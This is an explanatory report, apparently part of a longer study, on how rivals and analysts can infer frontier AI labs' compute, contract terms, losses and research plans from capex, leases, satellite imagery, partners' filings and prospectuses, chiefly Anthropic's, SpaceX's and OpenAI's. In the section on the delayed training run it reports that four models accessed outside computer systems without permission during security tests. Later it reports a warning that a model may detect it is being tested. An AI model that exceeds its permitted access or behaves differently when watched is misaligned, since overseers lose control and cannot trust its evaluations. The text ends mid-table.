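Leases that have not started are easier to miss because they appear only in the notes to the accounts. At the end of September, Alphabet had $152 billion of such leases and other obligations, along with $924 billion of purchase commitments. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports the total from Alphabet's quarterly filing as $1.08 trillion, some of it due after 2031. That is more than five times Alphabet's expected capex for 2026. But the commitments also cover energy and inventory, so an analyst cannot estimate the number of chips by dividing them by the price of a chip.

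Companies can also keep a data centre off their balance sheets. A technology company and outside investors set up a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists only to own the project. The investors own most of the vehicle, which usually borrows much of the cost. The vehicle builds the data centre, rents it to the technology company and repays its lenders from the rent. If the technology company doesn't control the vehicle under accounting rules, it can leave the vehicle's assets and debts out of its own accounts. The lease may also be short, with options to renew, which keeps the reported commitment small even if everyone expects the company to stay for decades.

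Meta owns 20% of two such projects, in Louisiana and Texas, which are expected to cost $41 billion in total. It has agreed to provide a fifth of the money and to start renting the Texas site in 2028 and the Louisiana site in 2029. The other investors' share is about $33 billion, almost as much as Meta's capex for the third quarter of 2026. An analyst who counted only Meta's capex would miss that share, and Fitzgerald was unsure whether the capex would include even Meta's own fifth. Anthropic's Big Sky deal, described earlier, is a similar arrangement for chips.

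These arrangements hide less than the accounts alone suggest, because the vehicle's lenders ask about its buildings and chips. An analyst who knows the vehicle exists may learn more from those lenders than from the tenant's quarterly report.

### Custom chips and better algorithms

Google's TPUs (tensor processing units) and Amazon's Trainium chips make the cost per chip harder to estimate. Nvidia's customers pay its profit margin on top of the cost of making the chip, while Google and Amazon pay manufacturers and design partners under mostly private terms. If Alphabet had put all its third-quarter capex into technical infrastructure, with 65% on servers and networking, it could have bought about 835,000 chips at $40,000 each or about 1.7 million at $20,000 each. The true number could be in between, but a chip count alone is of limited use because TPUs and Nvidia chips differ in speed.

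Google now sells TPUs too. It records chips made for sale as inventory rather than capex, so it can buy many chips without changing its capex. Amazon intends to sell Trainium outside its own data centres by the end of 2027. Its chip business already had annual revenue of more than $25 billion in July, according to Mint's *Amazon's cloud business grows 39%, but $42 billion in cash flows out* (2026). As these sales grow, more of the world's AI chips will be in data centres whose owners publish no accounts.

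Algorithms cause a deeper problem because a company can improve them without buying anything. Meta told investors in October that it expected to make its Muse model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If it succeeds, it could serve the same users with a tenth of the chips and use the rest for training, with no change in its capex. Similarly, a lab that found a training method needing a tenth of the compute could train a model as good as its rivals' on 15,000 chips instead of 150,000, but judging by its accounts, it would seem far behind.

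Capital spending shows investors when a company buys more computing power to build a better model, but it doesn't show that the company has a better idea until the company spends money on using it. This limit matters more than any accounting technique to a state that wants to hide a lead in AI.

### Checking the accounts against the buildings

An analyst can also estimate compute from electricity. A chip like the H100 needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so the 150,000 chips in the example would need about 225 megawatts. A site of that size is hard to hide because it needs rows of cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph, and a large power supply, which usually requires permits. If a company's capex suggests 150,000 new chips but its new sites have only 100 megawatts of power, then probably some of the chips are in storage or in someone else's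 building, or the company bought fewer than the analyst estimated.

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, combines satellite images, permits and company disclosures in its estimates for large data centres. Satellite images show how far construction has got and how much cooling a site has, and the amount of cooling indicates how much power the site can use. Permits can give the capacity of generators and the dates of planned extensions. Company disclosures can add details that satellite images don't show, such as the type of chip and the name of the tenant.

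Companies' statements about their buildings are less useful without details such as capacity. *Microsoft's profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending* (Martin, 2026) reports that Microsoft said it had added 24 data centres in the third quarter and 31 in the second. The lower count doesn't necessarily mean a slowdown, because the 24 could have more capacity than the 31.

Satellite images and permits are most useful where company accounts give the least information. A data centre that Meta will rent from a special-purpose vehicle looks the same from above as one that Meta owns, and observers can follow its construction for years before any rent appears in Meta's accounts. Images and permits also show where the compute is, which company-wide totals do not.

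But neither capital spending nor satellite images show what the chips are doing. A data centre that is training a new model looks much like one that is running existing models for customers. Outsiders therefore can't use these methods to find out how many chips trained a particular model or for how long. They need both numbers to estimate the training compute of a closed model. OpenAI, for example, declined to publish GPT-4's training compute when it released the model in 2023.

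## How suppliers, landlords and shareholders reveal a lab's contracts and losses

Satellite images and capital spending rarely show who is using a data centre or on what terms, but a lab's business partners often publish this information. A private lab can keep its own accounts confidential, but if it rents chips from a listed company or sells shares to one, that company has to report to its own shareholders. Confidentiality agreements don't remove this duty, and most allow disclosures that the law requires. The lab can ask its partner to redact a contract or leave out its name, but the partner decides how much it has to disclose and is liable if it discloses too little.

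A lab that wants privacy can choose to rent from private companies or from the largest cloud companies, whose totals can hide even very large contracts. SpaceX, with revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025, was too small to hide such a contract. But compute was scarce in 2026, and labs often had to take whatever capacity they could get.

### What a landlord's prospectus revealed

When Anthropic announced its deal with SpaceX in May 2026, it left out the price but said it would use all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX later disclosed the price, $1.25 billion a month, in its prospectus, and Anthropic then confirmed it to Business Insider, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

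A rival who divided this price by 220,000 chips would have overestimated the price per chip, at about $5,700 a month, because the contract also covered chips at a second site, Colossus II. The passage that Willison quoted from the May prospectus didn't include the number of chips there. On 3 June, SpaceX disclosed in its *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus, that Anthropic was renting approximately 325,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI).

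> $1.25 billion ÷ 325,000 GPUs = about $3,850 per GPU a month

An average month has 730 hours, so this comes to $5.27 an hour. The rival's first estimate would have been almost 50% too high, because it combined the right price with the wrong number of chips.

Even the corrected price is an average across Colossus 1's H100, H200 and GB200 chips, which differ greatly in speed, and the rent also covers ordinary processors, storage and networking. Google's contract with SpaceX shows how much prices can vary.

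| Customer (terms of June 2026) | Full monthly fee | GPUs | Per GPU a month | Per GPU an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.25 billion | 325,000 | $3,850 | $5.27 |
| Google | $920 million | 110,000 | $8,360 | $11.46 |

Google agreed to pay more than twice as much per GPU. The figures in the table don't show why, but Google may be getting newer chips, or SpaceX may have been able to charge more a month later.

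The contract was weak evidence of a giant training run, because The Deep Dive reported that Anthropic would use the chips mainly for inference, meaning running finished models for customers. Under the earlier example's assumptions (H100 speed, 40% utilisation and 90 days), 325,000 GPUs could perform about 10²⁷ operations, roughly 27 times the training compute of Meta's largest Llama 3 model. Even if Anthropic used them mainly for inference, the contract may have freed some of its other chips for training.

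The landlord, SpaceX, also trains frontier models, and in May it described the deal as a way to make money from "unused compute capacity". A frontier lab with hundreds of thousands of idle chips is either adding chips faster than its researchers can use them or struggling to find good uses for them. In the corresponding passage of the June amendment, SpaceX referred instead to "a portion of the compute capacity" and added that it has enough for its own models.

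Readers could also estimate how profitable the rental was. Morningstar compared the rent with the building cost that SpaceX had deleted from its draft, $2.7 million per megawatt, and concluded that SpaceX could recover its spending in under a month. That cost can't include the chips, because a megawatt supports about 670 H100s, which would cost around $27 million at $40,000 each. At the same price, 325,000 chips would cost $13 billion, or more than ten months of Anthropic's rent. This is still a very quick return, which suggests that compute was scarce in the spring of 2026.

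### The same contract in the tenant's filing

Anthropic's prospectus gave new terms in October. Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX by some point in 2029, paying about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. Cape Fear Advisors compared these terms with SpaceX's filings. Its account of the June terms matches SpaceX's amendment, and it noticed that the October figures don't fit the old end date of May 2029.

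The 30 months from December 2026 to May 2029 would cost $93 billion at the full rate. Even if Anthropic had paid the full rate from the start, the previous seven months would add only $21.7 billion, for a total of $114.7 billion. That is $5.8 billion below the ceiling. Either the contracts now end later in 2029, or the companies left some room under the ceiling.

A rival that knew Anthropic's higher rent to the nearest $100 million could still misjudge its number of chips by a factor of two. At Anthropic's June price per GPU, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 806,000 GPUs, but at Google's price it would rent about 371,000. If Anthropic kept its original 325,000 at the June price and paid Google's price for the rest, it would have about 546,000.

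The ceiling is also a poor guide to what Anthropic has to pay, as IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* pointed out. Under the June terms, Anthropic was firmly committed to about six months' rent, or at most $7.5 billion. Under the October terms, if either side gave notice on both contracts as soon as it could, Anthropic would owe at most about $22 billion for December onwards, less than a fifth of the ceiling.

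Other suppliers' disclosures help explain why Anthropic might want such short contracts. TeraWulf, a listed data centre company, reported a 20-year lease to Anthropic of about 401 megawatts, enough to power about 270,000 chips like the H100, with delivery from late 2027 to 2028. The chipmaker AMD announced in July that it would supply Anthropic with up to two gigawatts of capacity, the first half in early 2027. Cape Fear Advisors inferred that Anthropic was using SpaceX temporarily until its own capacity arrived, and would drop SpaceX's chips first. The October exit dates are consistent with this, but the much higher rent shows that Anthropic's need for the temporary capacity had grown.

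A landlord's terms can reveal what it has not built yet. SpaceX had to deliver Google's chips by 30 September and would charge the full fee only from October. Cape Fear Advisors argued that SpaceX would have charged the full fee immediately if the chips had already been running, because waiting cost it about $2.76 billion over three months. This inference is reasonable, but a customer might also negotiate a discount while moving its work to a new data centre.

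### Who is Customer B?

SpaceX has not named Anthropic in a filing since its final prospectus. But the 10% rule described earlier required it to report Customer B's share of its revenue, which was $14.575 billion in the third quarter.

> 34.5% × $14.575 billion = $5.03 billion, or about $1.68 billion a month

This is more than the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic agreed to in the spring and less than the $3.1 billion due from December, as expected while SpaceX was adding capacity.

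Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* that Customer B buys computing power from SpaceX's AI division, now called Super Intelligence. Google, the division's other large customer with a published contract, would have paid only $2.76 billion for the quarter even at its full rate, so Anthropic was the only known customer large enough to be Customer B.

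The other unnamed customer, Customer A, is probably not Google. It supplied 16.6% of SpaceX's revenue, or about $2.42 billion. The AI division earned around $7.56 billion in the quarter, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*, and subtracting Customer B leaves $2.53 billion. If Customer A were Google, only about $110 million would be left for everything else the division sells, yet the division had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter, before either contract began. Infobae's *Anthropic ya es el mayor cliente de SpaceX* (2026) suggested that Customer A could be US government agencies collectively, which supplied about a fifth of SpaceX's revenue in 2025. US accounting rules count the federal government as a single customer.

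No other customer reached 10% of revenue, so if Customer A is the government, Google paid SpaceX less than $1.46 billion in the third quarter. The rule lets outsiders put an upper limit on payments even from customers that aren't listed.

Customer B is very likely Anthropic, because the arithmetic fits what a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, but this isn't proof. Bloomberg relied on that one person, and Anthropic declined to comment. SpaceX doesn't file its ordinary compute contracts, so it could have a large customer that outsiders don't know about. Revenue for a quarter can also differ from the rent due in it, because accountants sometimes spread fees over the life of a contract.

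### When outsiders name the wrong lab

An unnamed customer is much harder to identify without a published contract to compare with. In the quarter ending in October 2024, three unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of Nvidia's revenue of $35.1 billion, or about $4.2 billion each. Quartz's *3 Nvidia customers have each spent $10 billion on chips this year* listed Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Tesla as probably among Nvidia's top buyers. But Nvidia sells many of its chips to manufacturers that build them into servers for other companies. A customer in its accounts may therefore be a manufacturer buying for several cloud companies.

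Broadcom, which helps Google and others design AI chips, disclosed even less. In September 2025, its chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors that a new customer had ordered more than $10 billion of AI systems. Many analysts and journalists concluded that the customer was OpenAI, which was known to be designing a chip with Broadcom. In October, OpenAI and Broadcom announced plans for 10 gigawatts of custom chips, which seemed to confirm the guess, but a Broadcom executive said that OpenAI had not placed the $10 billion order. In December, Tan revealed that the customer was Anthropic, which had ordered systems containing Google's TPUs and had since placed a second order for $11 billion.

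Outsiders had known the size of the order for three months, but many thought it came from OpenAI rather than Anthropic. They also mistook a purchase of Google's existing chips for the launch of a new OpenAI chip. A rival that relied on this interpretation would have overestimated OpenAI and underestimated Anthropic.

Broadcom was more open in 2026. In March, Tan said the company would supply Anthropic with about one gigawatt of TPU capacity that year and more than three gigawatts in 2027. InterCapital's *meet the father of claude* says an April agreement covered about 3.5 gigawatts from 2027 to 2031. Outsiders can check gigawatts against the power supply of actual buildings, which makes them more useful than dollars in one respect.

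Converting gigawatts back into dollars is less reliable. If the two 2025 orders, worth $21 billion, paid for the first gigawatt, then 3.5 gigawatts would cost about $74 billion. But Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on Anthropic's draft prospectus, put Anthropic's bill for Broadcom's TPUs at more than $160 billion. An analyst with only Broadcom's statements would have underestimated the bill by more than half. The larger sum may cover more chips, more years or higher prices.

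Oracle's filings revealed a contract with OpenAI well before the computing began. In June 2025, Oracle reported that it had signed a cloud contract with an unnamed customer worth more than $30 billion a year, starting in its 2028 financial year, which begins in June 2027. In September, it reported that its remaining performance obligations, or contracted revenue it hasn't yet earned, had risen by $317 billion in three months to $455 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported the next day that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over roughly five years.

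An outsider couldn't assign the whole increase to OpenAI just because the two sums appear to match, since Oracle said it had signed four large contracts with three customers during the quarter. The filings were most informative about timing, because rivals could learn from them two years in advance that an Oracle customer expected to need an enormous amount of compute from 2027.

### Working out OpenAI's losses from Microsoft's accounts

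Investors' accounts can reveal how much money a private lab is losing. A company with a large but not controlling stake in another usually has to use the equity method, which means adding its share of the other company's profit or loss to its own results. If outsiders know the stake, they can work out the whole loss:

> Lab's loss = investor's reported share of the loss ÷ investor's stake

Microsoft accounted for OpenAI in this way, and reported that OpenAI had reduced its net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter from July to September 2025. Its quarterly filing put the loss before tax at $4.1 billion. Dividing either figure by Microsoft's stake gives an estimate of OpenAI's total loss, but the result also depends on which stake is used. Microsoft held about 27% after OpenAI's restructuring on 28 October, and said it had previously held 32.5%, leaving aside recent funding rounds.

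| Microsoft's share of the loss | Divided by 27% | Divided by 32.5% |
|---|---|---|
| $3.1 billion, after tax | $11.5 billion | $9.5 billion |
| $4.1 billion, before tax | $15.2 billion | $12.6 billion |

The most widely repeated estimates were $11.5 billion and about $12 billion or more. The best of the four is probably $12.6 billion. The after-tax figure is too low because it includes Microsoft's tax saving on the loss, which is unrelated to OpenAI's results. The 27% stake is wrong because it dates from four weeks after the quarter ended. But 32.5% may be slightly too high, since it ignores shares that OpenAI had sold to other investors, and a smaller stake would imply a larger loss. OpenAI's investors at the time also held rights to a limited share of its profits rather than ordinary shares, so Microsoft's share of the losses may not have equalled its stake.

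Later reports allow a rough check of the estimate. The Information reported that OpenAI lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, and its audited accounts showed a loss of $38.5 billion for the year. That leaves $25 billion for the second half, or an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. The agreement is partly luck, because the loss may have differed between the two quarters, but the method gave the right scale.

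A loss of this kind can include charges that aren't spending. More than half of OpenAI's loss in the first half of 2025 came from a change in the estimated value of its investors' rights, which cost it no cash. A rival that treated the whole loss as spending on compute and researchers would have greatly overestimated both.

The method has since become less reliable. In the next quarter Microsoft reported a net gain of $7.6 billion from OpenAI, mainly because the restructuring had increased the accounting value of its stake. Dividing that by 27% would suggest that OpenAI had made a $28 billion profit in three months. New share sales, such as OpenAI's in early 2026, can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. The calculation works only if outsiders can separate such gains from Microsoft's share of OpenAI's ordinary losses and know Microsoft's stake after each round.

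Readers can't calculate Anthropic's losses from Amazon's accounts, because Amazon values its Anthropic preferred stock at an estimated market price. Amazon raised that value by $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to AllMind. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of the year, a figure Parekh took from its draft prospectus.

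## What AI developers' own prospectuses reveal

Anthropic published a 335-page prospectus on 26 October 2026. Until then, outsiders had to piece together its contracts and losses from its partners' accounts and from leaks. Amendments on 2 and 10 November added its third-quarter results and the total value of its compute contracts. For the first time, rivals could read a detailed account of a frontier lab's finances that the lab had written itself and was legally liable for.

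### How much compute goes to research

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. It did not say how much of this went into building new models, which is what a rival would most like to know. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) worked out a minimum by subtracting the $2.38 billion spent on serving paying customers, listed in the accounts as "cost of revenue", and the cost of free access to Claude, which it estimated at $640 million at most. That leaves at least $5.93 billion.

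> $8.95 billion − $2.38 billion − $0.64 billion = $5.93 billion, or 66% of the total

The remaining $5.93 billion paid for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The figure could be higher, because cost of revenue usually includes some non-compute expenses, such as customer support. The same subtraction for the first half of 2025 shows how quickly this spending grew.

| Billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
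|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |
| Minimum share for training, research and internal use | about 51% | 66% |

Revenue grew 14-fold over the same period, but the cost of serving customers only slightly more than doubled, so most of the extra compute went to research and internal use. Neither Anthropic's revenue nor its suppliers' accounts could have shown this.

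An outsider can use the method described earlier to estimate how much computing the $5.93 billion could buy. At $3,850 per GPU a month, the price Anthropic first agreed with SpaceX, it would rent about 257,000 GPUs for six months. If these ran at the speed of an H100 and 40% utilisation, they could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations, roughly 42 times the training compute of Meta's largest Llama 3 model. But no single model received all of this, because researchers run many small experiments and train models that never go on sale, and Anthropic's staff use Claude heavily in their own work.

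The price per GPU may also be wrong. In the third quarter, Anthropic's compute bill rose to about $9.9 billion, more than in the whole first half. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reported that one of the main reasons for Anthropic's operating loss that quarter was $5 billion of short-term capacity, which cost much more than its multi-year contracts. SpaceX received almost the same amount, $5.03 billion, from Customer B in the same three months.

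The match could be a coincidence, but SpaceX's contracts have unusually short notice periods, so Anthropic may well count them as short-term. If it does, the two filings together indicate that Customer B is Anthropic and that SpaceX charges it much more than it normally pays. In that case, $5.93 billion would have paid for more than 257,000 GPUs.

Anthropic treats its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and did not disclose how it divides it between training, research and customers. In September it said on its blog that safety work had received 6% of the compute for AI research and development in a sample week in July, as The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reported. The draft prospectus that Reuters obtained gave no figure for safety research. Anthropic could choose a single week for its blog, but a misleading figure in a prospectus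 would have exposed it to lawsuits.

The accounts also show that a lack of money was not holding Anthropic back. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It told investors that customers consistently wanted more compute than it had, so a rival could conclude that Anthropic would have used more chips if it could have got them sooner.

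### What Anthropic has ordered

A lab's contracts show how much compute it expects to have in later years. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), so rivals can learn about its plans long before the chips arrive. The table groups the largest deals in the October prospectus by chip type, using the amounts that Tom's Hardware collected. Nscale and Lambda are smaller companies that rent out Nvidia chips.

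| Chips | Supplier and amount | Total | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's TPUs | Broadcom, about $161.2 billion; Google, at least $114.5 billion; further capacity from Google and others, $125–150 billion (estimate) | $401–426 billion | 2026 to 2033 |
| Nvidia GPUs | SpaceX, up to $120.5 billion; Microsoft, at least $44.9 billion; Nscale, up to $44.6 billion; Lambda, about $41.3 billion | about $251 billion | 2026 to 2034 |
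| Amazon's Trainium and other chips | Amazon, at least $110 billion | $110 billion | 2026 to 2036 |
| AMD's Instinct | AMD, more than $20 billion | $20 billion | from 2027 |

TPUs account for just over half of the money. Nvidia can see from this that one of the largest buyers of AI chips is mostly ordering a competitor's product, and governments can see which supply chains Anthropic depends on. Anthropic also warned investors that most of the world's capacity to make advanced chips is in Taiwan.

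However, the table is a poor guide to the chips Anthropic uses today, because most of the contracts cover future years and a dollar buys different amounts of computing from each supplier. Anthropic did not disclose the share of each type of chip, the power they use in gigawatts, or how its Amazon contract is split by chip.

The table also leaves out a large part of what Anthropic has promised to pay. On 2 November, the company reported a total of $895.4 billion, which excludes the $125–150 billion TPU estimate and the AMD deal because neither has a fixed price. The other seven deals come to about $644 billion, counting the roughly $121 billion that Anthropic owed Google by then. That leaves about $250 billion for contracts the table doesn't list. Some of this is probably rent for data centres, such as TeraWulf's 20-year lease, and some may be interest on the Broadcom leases.

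The highest of the October estimates, $807 billion, looks fairly accurate in hindsight, though partly by luck. The Indian Express (2026) explained that this figure, a count by The New York Times, included deals whose final cost depended on conditions such as how much capacity suppliers delivered. The count therefore included about $170 billion that Anthropic would leave out of its own total, and omitted an even larger amount that Anthropic would include.

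The payment dates are more useful than the total. Anthropic expected to pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months to September 2027 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due between 2031 and 2045. In the third quarter of 2026, its compute spending was running at about $39 billion a year.

| Period | Committed spending per year |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026 (actual rate) | about $39 billion |
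| October 2026 to September 2027 | about $70 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | about $116 billion on average |

A competitor can therefore expect Anthropic's annual compute spending to almost double within a year and roughly triple by the end of the decade, even if Anthropic signs no more contracts, and it will almost certainly sign more. The amendment of 10 November put the total at $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs* (2026), $5.5 billion more than eight days earlier. Spending could also be lower, because Anthropic can leave some contracts early, including the one with SpaceX.

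The November amendments were important because the table for these figures was blank in the October version. Augment found that the table was also blank in Anthropic's first confidential draft and in five later ones, but that Anthropic had changed its rows. The first draft listed property leases and equipment leases separately, while the public version divided leases into operating and finance leases, which are accounting categories. An outsider could have used the original rows, once filled in, to estimate how much Anthropic was spending on buildings and how much on chips.

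Successive versions of the prospectus also show how quickly the contracts were growing. A late draft seen by The Wall Street Journal put Anthropic's minimum payments to Microsoft at $31 billion, Mowshowitz noted. The public version put them at $44.9 billion. Unless the Journal was counting something different, Anthropic increased its minimum commitment by nearly half while preparing to go public.

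### The delayed training run

In the list of risks in its prospectus, Anthropic said it had recently delayed pretraining a new frontier base model, the kind from which it develops its products, for more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft of model weights and intellectual property. It also disclosed in the prospectus that four of its models had accessed outside computer systems without permission during security tests, and that it had since suspended some tests and training.

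The law on half-truths probably explains why Anthropic mentioned the delay. The company warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress and reduce its revenue. Leaving out a delay that had already happened would have risked a lawsuit like the one over Google+. Labs usually keep training schedules secret, but the rules on risk warnings make it hard to hide a serious setback while selling shares.

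Some journalists misread the disclosure. Anthropic had only postponed the start of a training run, but NDTV's headline, *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, suggested that it had stopped one already under way. The difference matters to a rival, because a lab that stops halfway has a partly trained model to return to, while a lab that hasn't started may still be designing its model.

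Anthropic gave no dates in the prospectus, and the move from November to January became public only through Amodei's essay of 30 November, which he was under no obligation to publish. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, he also wrote that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and had built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

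Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* argued that Amodei was announcing the delay that Anthropic had already disclosed in October. This is plausible, since both statements concern the pretraining of the next model and give security as a reason. But Anthropic hasn't confirmed it, and the delay could have grown since October.

The same post pointed out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see the training begin. It still argued that Anthropic had delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. This is a sensible way to read both statements. Investors have good reason to believe that there was a delay of more than a month, but they have only Anthropic's word for the dates.

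Even a vague disclosure of a delay is useful to competitors. Amodei wrote that leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart and that Chinese models are usually six to twelve months behind. By his estimate, a six-week delay would shorten Anthropic's lead over Chinese labs by between an eighth and a quarter. Anyone hoping to steal the weights could also learn from the disclosure that Anthropic considered its existing protection too weak for the next model.

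Anthropic's other statements about training were too general to help a rival. It said that a training run may last weeks or months, may fail and costs "many millions of dollars", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on research and internal use in six months, so this description could apply to almost any model it trained.

### What the prospectus shows about research plans

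Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, partly because he read the company's statements about competition to mean that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't. Labs often describe ambitious plans to attract investors, so the numbers are better evidence that Anthropic is acting on this one.

Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The company's revenue over the previous 12 months was about 13 times as high as a year earlier, while its staff had grown by about 170%, to 5,300. These figures, along with the rapid growth in compute for research and internal use, are consistent with Anthropic using AI for much of its own technical work.

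But none of these figures measures how close Anthropic is to its goal. A model can write nearly all of a company's code while people still decide what to build and check the results. Revenue per employee can rise because of higher demand or prices. In his November essay, Amodei said AI systems could not yet build their own successors without human help but might be able to in the near future. A reader of the prospectus alone couldn't have told whether that point was months or years away.

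Anthropic was much more guarded about its methods. It did not disclose the size of its models, what data it trains them on or which new algorithms it uses. Investors can judge a business without these details, and competitors could copy them. Since April 2026 Anthropic had signed contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Investors learned when the payments were due and whether Anthropic could cancel, but not what it planned to train on the chips.

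### Why revenue is a poor measure of capability

The prospectus contains no test results for unreleased models, so outsiders have to infer Anthropic's technical strength from its sales. This evidence initially appears strong, because existing business customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier (a net revenue retention of about 900%).

Changes in growth are harder to interpret. Revenue rose by about 144% from the first quarter to the second, but by only 47% from the second to the third. Mowshowitz attributed much of the slowdown to Anthropic's models, since users had disliked several versions of Claude Opus and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also said customers might use AI less in summer.

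Anthropic's shortage of compute is another possible explanation. The $5 billion of short-term capacity suggests that the shortage continued in the third quarter. A lab that sells everything it can supply can grow only as fast as its chips arrive or its models become cheaper to run, so its revenue is weak evidence of whether a new model is better than the last. An outsider with only the accounts could not tell whether a disappointing model or a lack of chips had limited growth.

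Some of the revenue also comes from customers Anthropic does not want. It estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found had broken its rules. Some developers also pay to use Claude to train their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) noted that the amended filing gave no further detail on how much revenue came from distillation. That detail would be useful because a rival's willingness to pay for Claude's answers would be a good sign of the model's quality.

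Prices and profit margins can reveal progress in efficiency. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5, released in September, cost customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and that the company had kept its profit margins. If its percentage margin on each task stayed the same, its own cost per task must also have fallen by about 40%. A rival could infer that Anthropic had found a much cheaper way to run its models, but not how.

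A separate review revealed more about capability than the prospectus did. Anthropic invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to examine internal data and interview its staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR's researchers believed that help from AI was a large part of the reason. A rival would want to know this about Anthropic's main plan, and it became public because Anthropic chose to invite METR.

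Even Anthropic may not know everything its models can do. In the draft that Reuters saw, it warned that a model may detect that it is being tested, and that some abilities may be discovered only after release. Even a full set of test results might therefore not have shown investors everything the models could do.

### How SpaceX's AI segment compares

SpaceX's May 2026 prospectus and later reports allow a comparison with a lab that belongs to a larger company. Revenue from its AI segment rose about ninefold, from $818 million in the first quarter of 2026 to around $7.56 billion in the third, but demand for its Grok models may not have grown as much.

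But most of the increase came from rent. If Customer B is Anthropic, it supplied about two-thirds of the segment's third-quarter revenue, and Google was renting chips too. Outsiders can't repeat Tom's Hardware's subtraction for this segment, because SpaceX does not separate the cost of running Grok for customers from the costs of training it and running chips for other labs.

SpaceX was more specific about Grok 5 than Anthropic was about its next model, which it did not name. SpaceX probably wanted to show investors that its expensive data centre was in use, while Anthropic had to explain a problem. Both companies disclosed part of their training schedules because it mattered to their business.

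Of the four kinds of information, a prospectus therefore reveals scale most fully, including how much computing power a lab has ordered for later years. It reveals the timing of new chips fairly well, but the timing of new models only when a company wants to advertise its progress or has to admit a delay. It shows the general direction of research but not the methods. It reveals least about the capability of unreleased models, and a lab could have an exceptionally powerful one without having to change much in the document.

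## Fundraising pitches and leaked investor papers

Anthropic raised money privately for five years before it published a prospectus, and OpenAI still raises money privately. Companies describe their plans more freely in private rounds than in public documents because they expect investors to keep the plans confidential. Some of the papers they give investors leak, and these contain plans and forecasts that labs rarely publish, but outsiders have to work out which parts are facts and which are salesmanship.

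### How a private round works

A round usually begins with a pitch, often a short presentation called a deck, in which the company explains how much money it wants and how it would spend it. Interested investors sign a confidentiality agreement and get access to a data room, an online folder of accounts, contracts and budgets. They then check the company's claims, which is called due diligence. Their accountants compare the reported revenue with bank records, their lawyers read the largest contracts and their engineers may test the product.

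The public sees very little of what companies tell investors when raising money. A company that uses the most common exemption from SEC registration must file a short notice, Form D, within 15 days of the first sale. The form lists the company's directors and top executives, the amount sold and the number of investors, but not the investors' names, the company's accounts or its business plan. Outsiders usually learn more from the company's own announcement, which is partly advertising. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic announced its $65 billion round in May 2026 alongside the release of Claude Opus 4.8 and a promise to release its Mythos model widely within weeks.

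Larger rounds need more investors, so more people read the confidential papers. As an illustration, suppose investors contribute $50 million each to a $300 million round and $1 billion each to a $65 billion round. The first round needs six investors and the second needs 65. If the company opens its data room to three candidates for every one that invests, and each candidate assigns 15 employees, lawyers and accountants, about 270 people see the papers in the first round and about 2,900 in the second. Few funds can put many billions into one company, so a lab that needs tens of billions has to approach a lot of them.

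A January 2026 presentation by the investment firm Coatue, containing the firm's forecasts for Anthropic, also leaked, according to Telugu Times' *Claude AI*. A lab can watermark its own documents to trace a leak, but it has much less control over what its investors write.

### Anthropic's pitch of 2023

In April 2023 the news site TechCrunch obtained a pitch deck that Anthropic was using to raise $300 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion. Anthropic planned a model called Claude-Next that would be ten times as powerful as the AI available at the time, according to AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023). It expected to spend $1 billion over 18 months and to train the model with about 10²⁵ operations on tens of thousands of GPUs. Enough time has passed to compare these plans with what happened.

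| What Anthropic told investors in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
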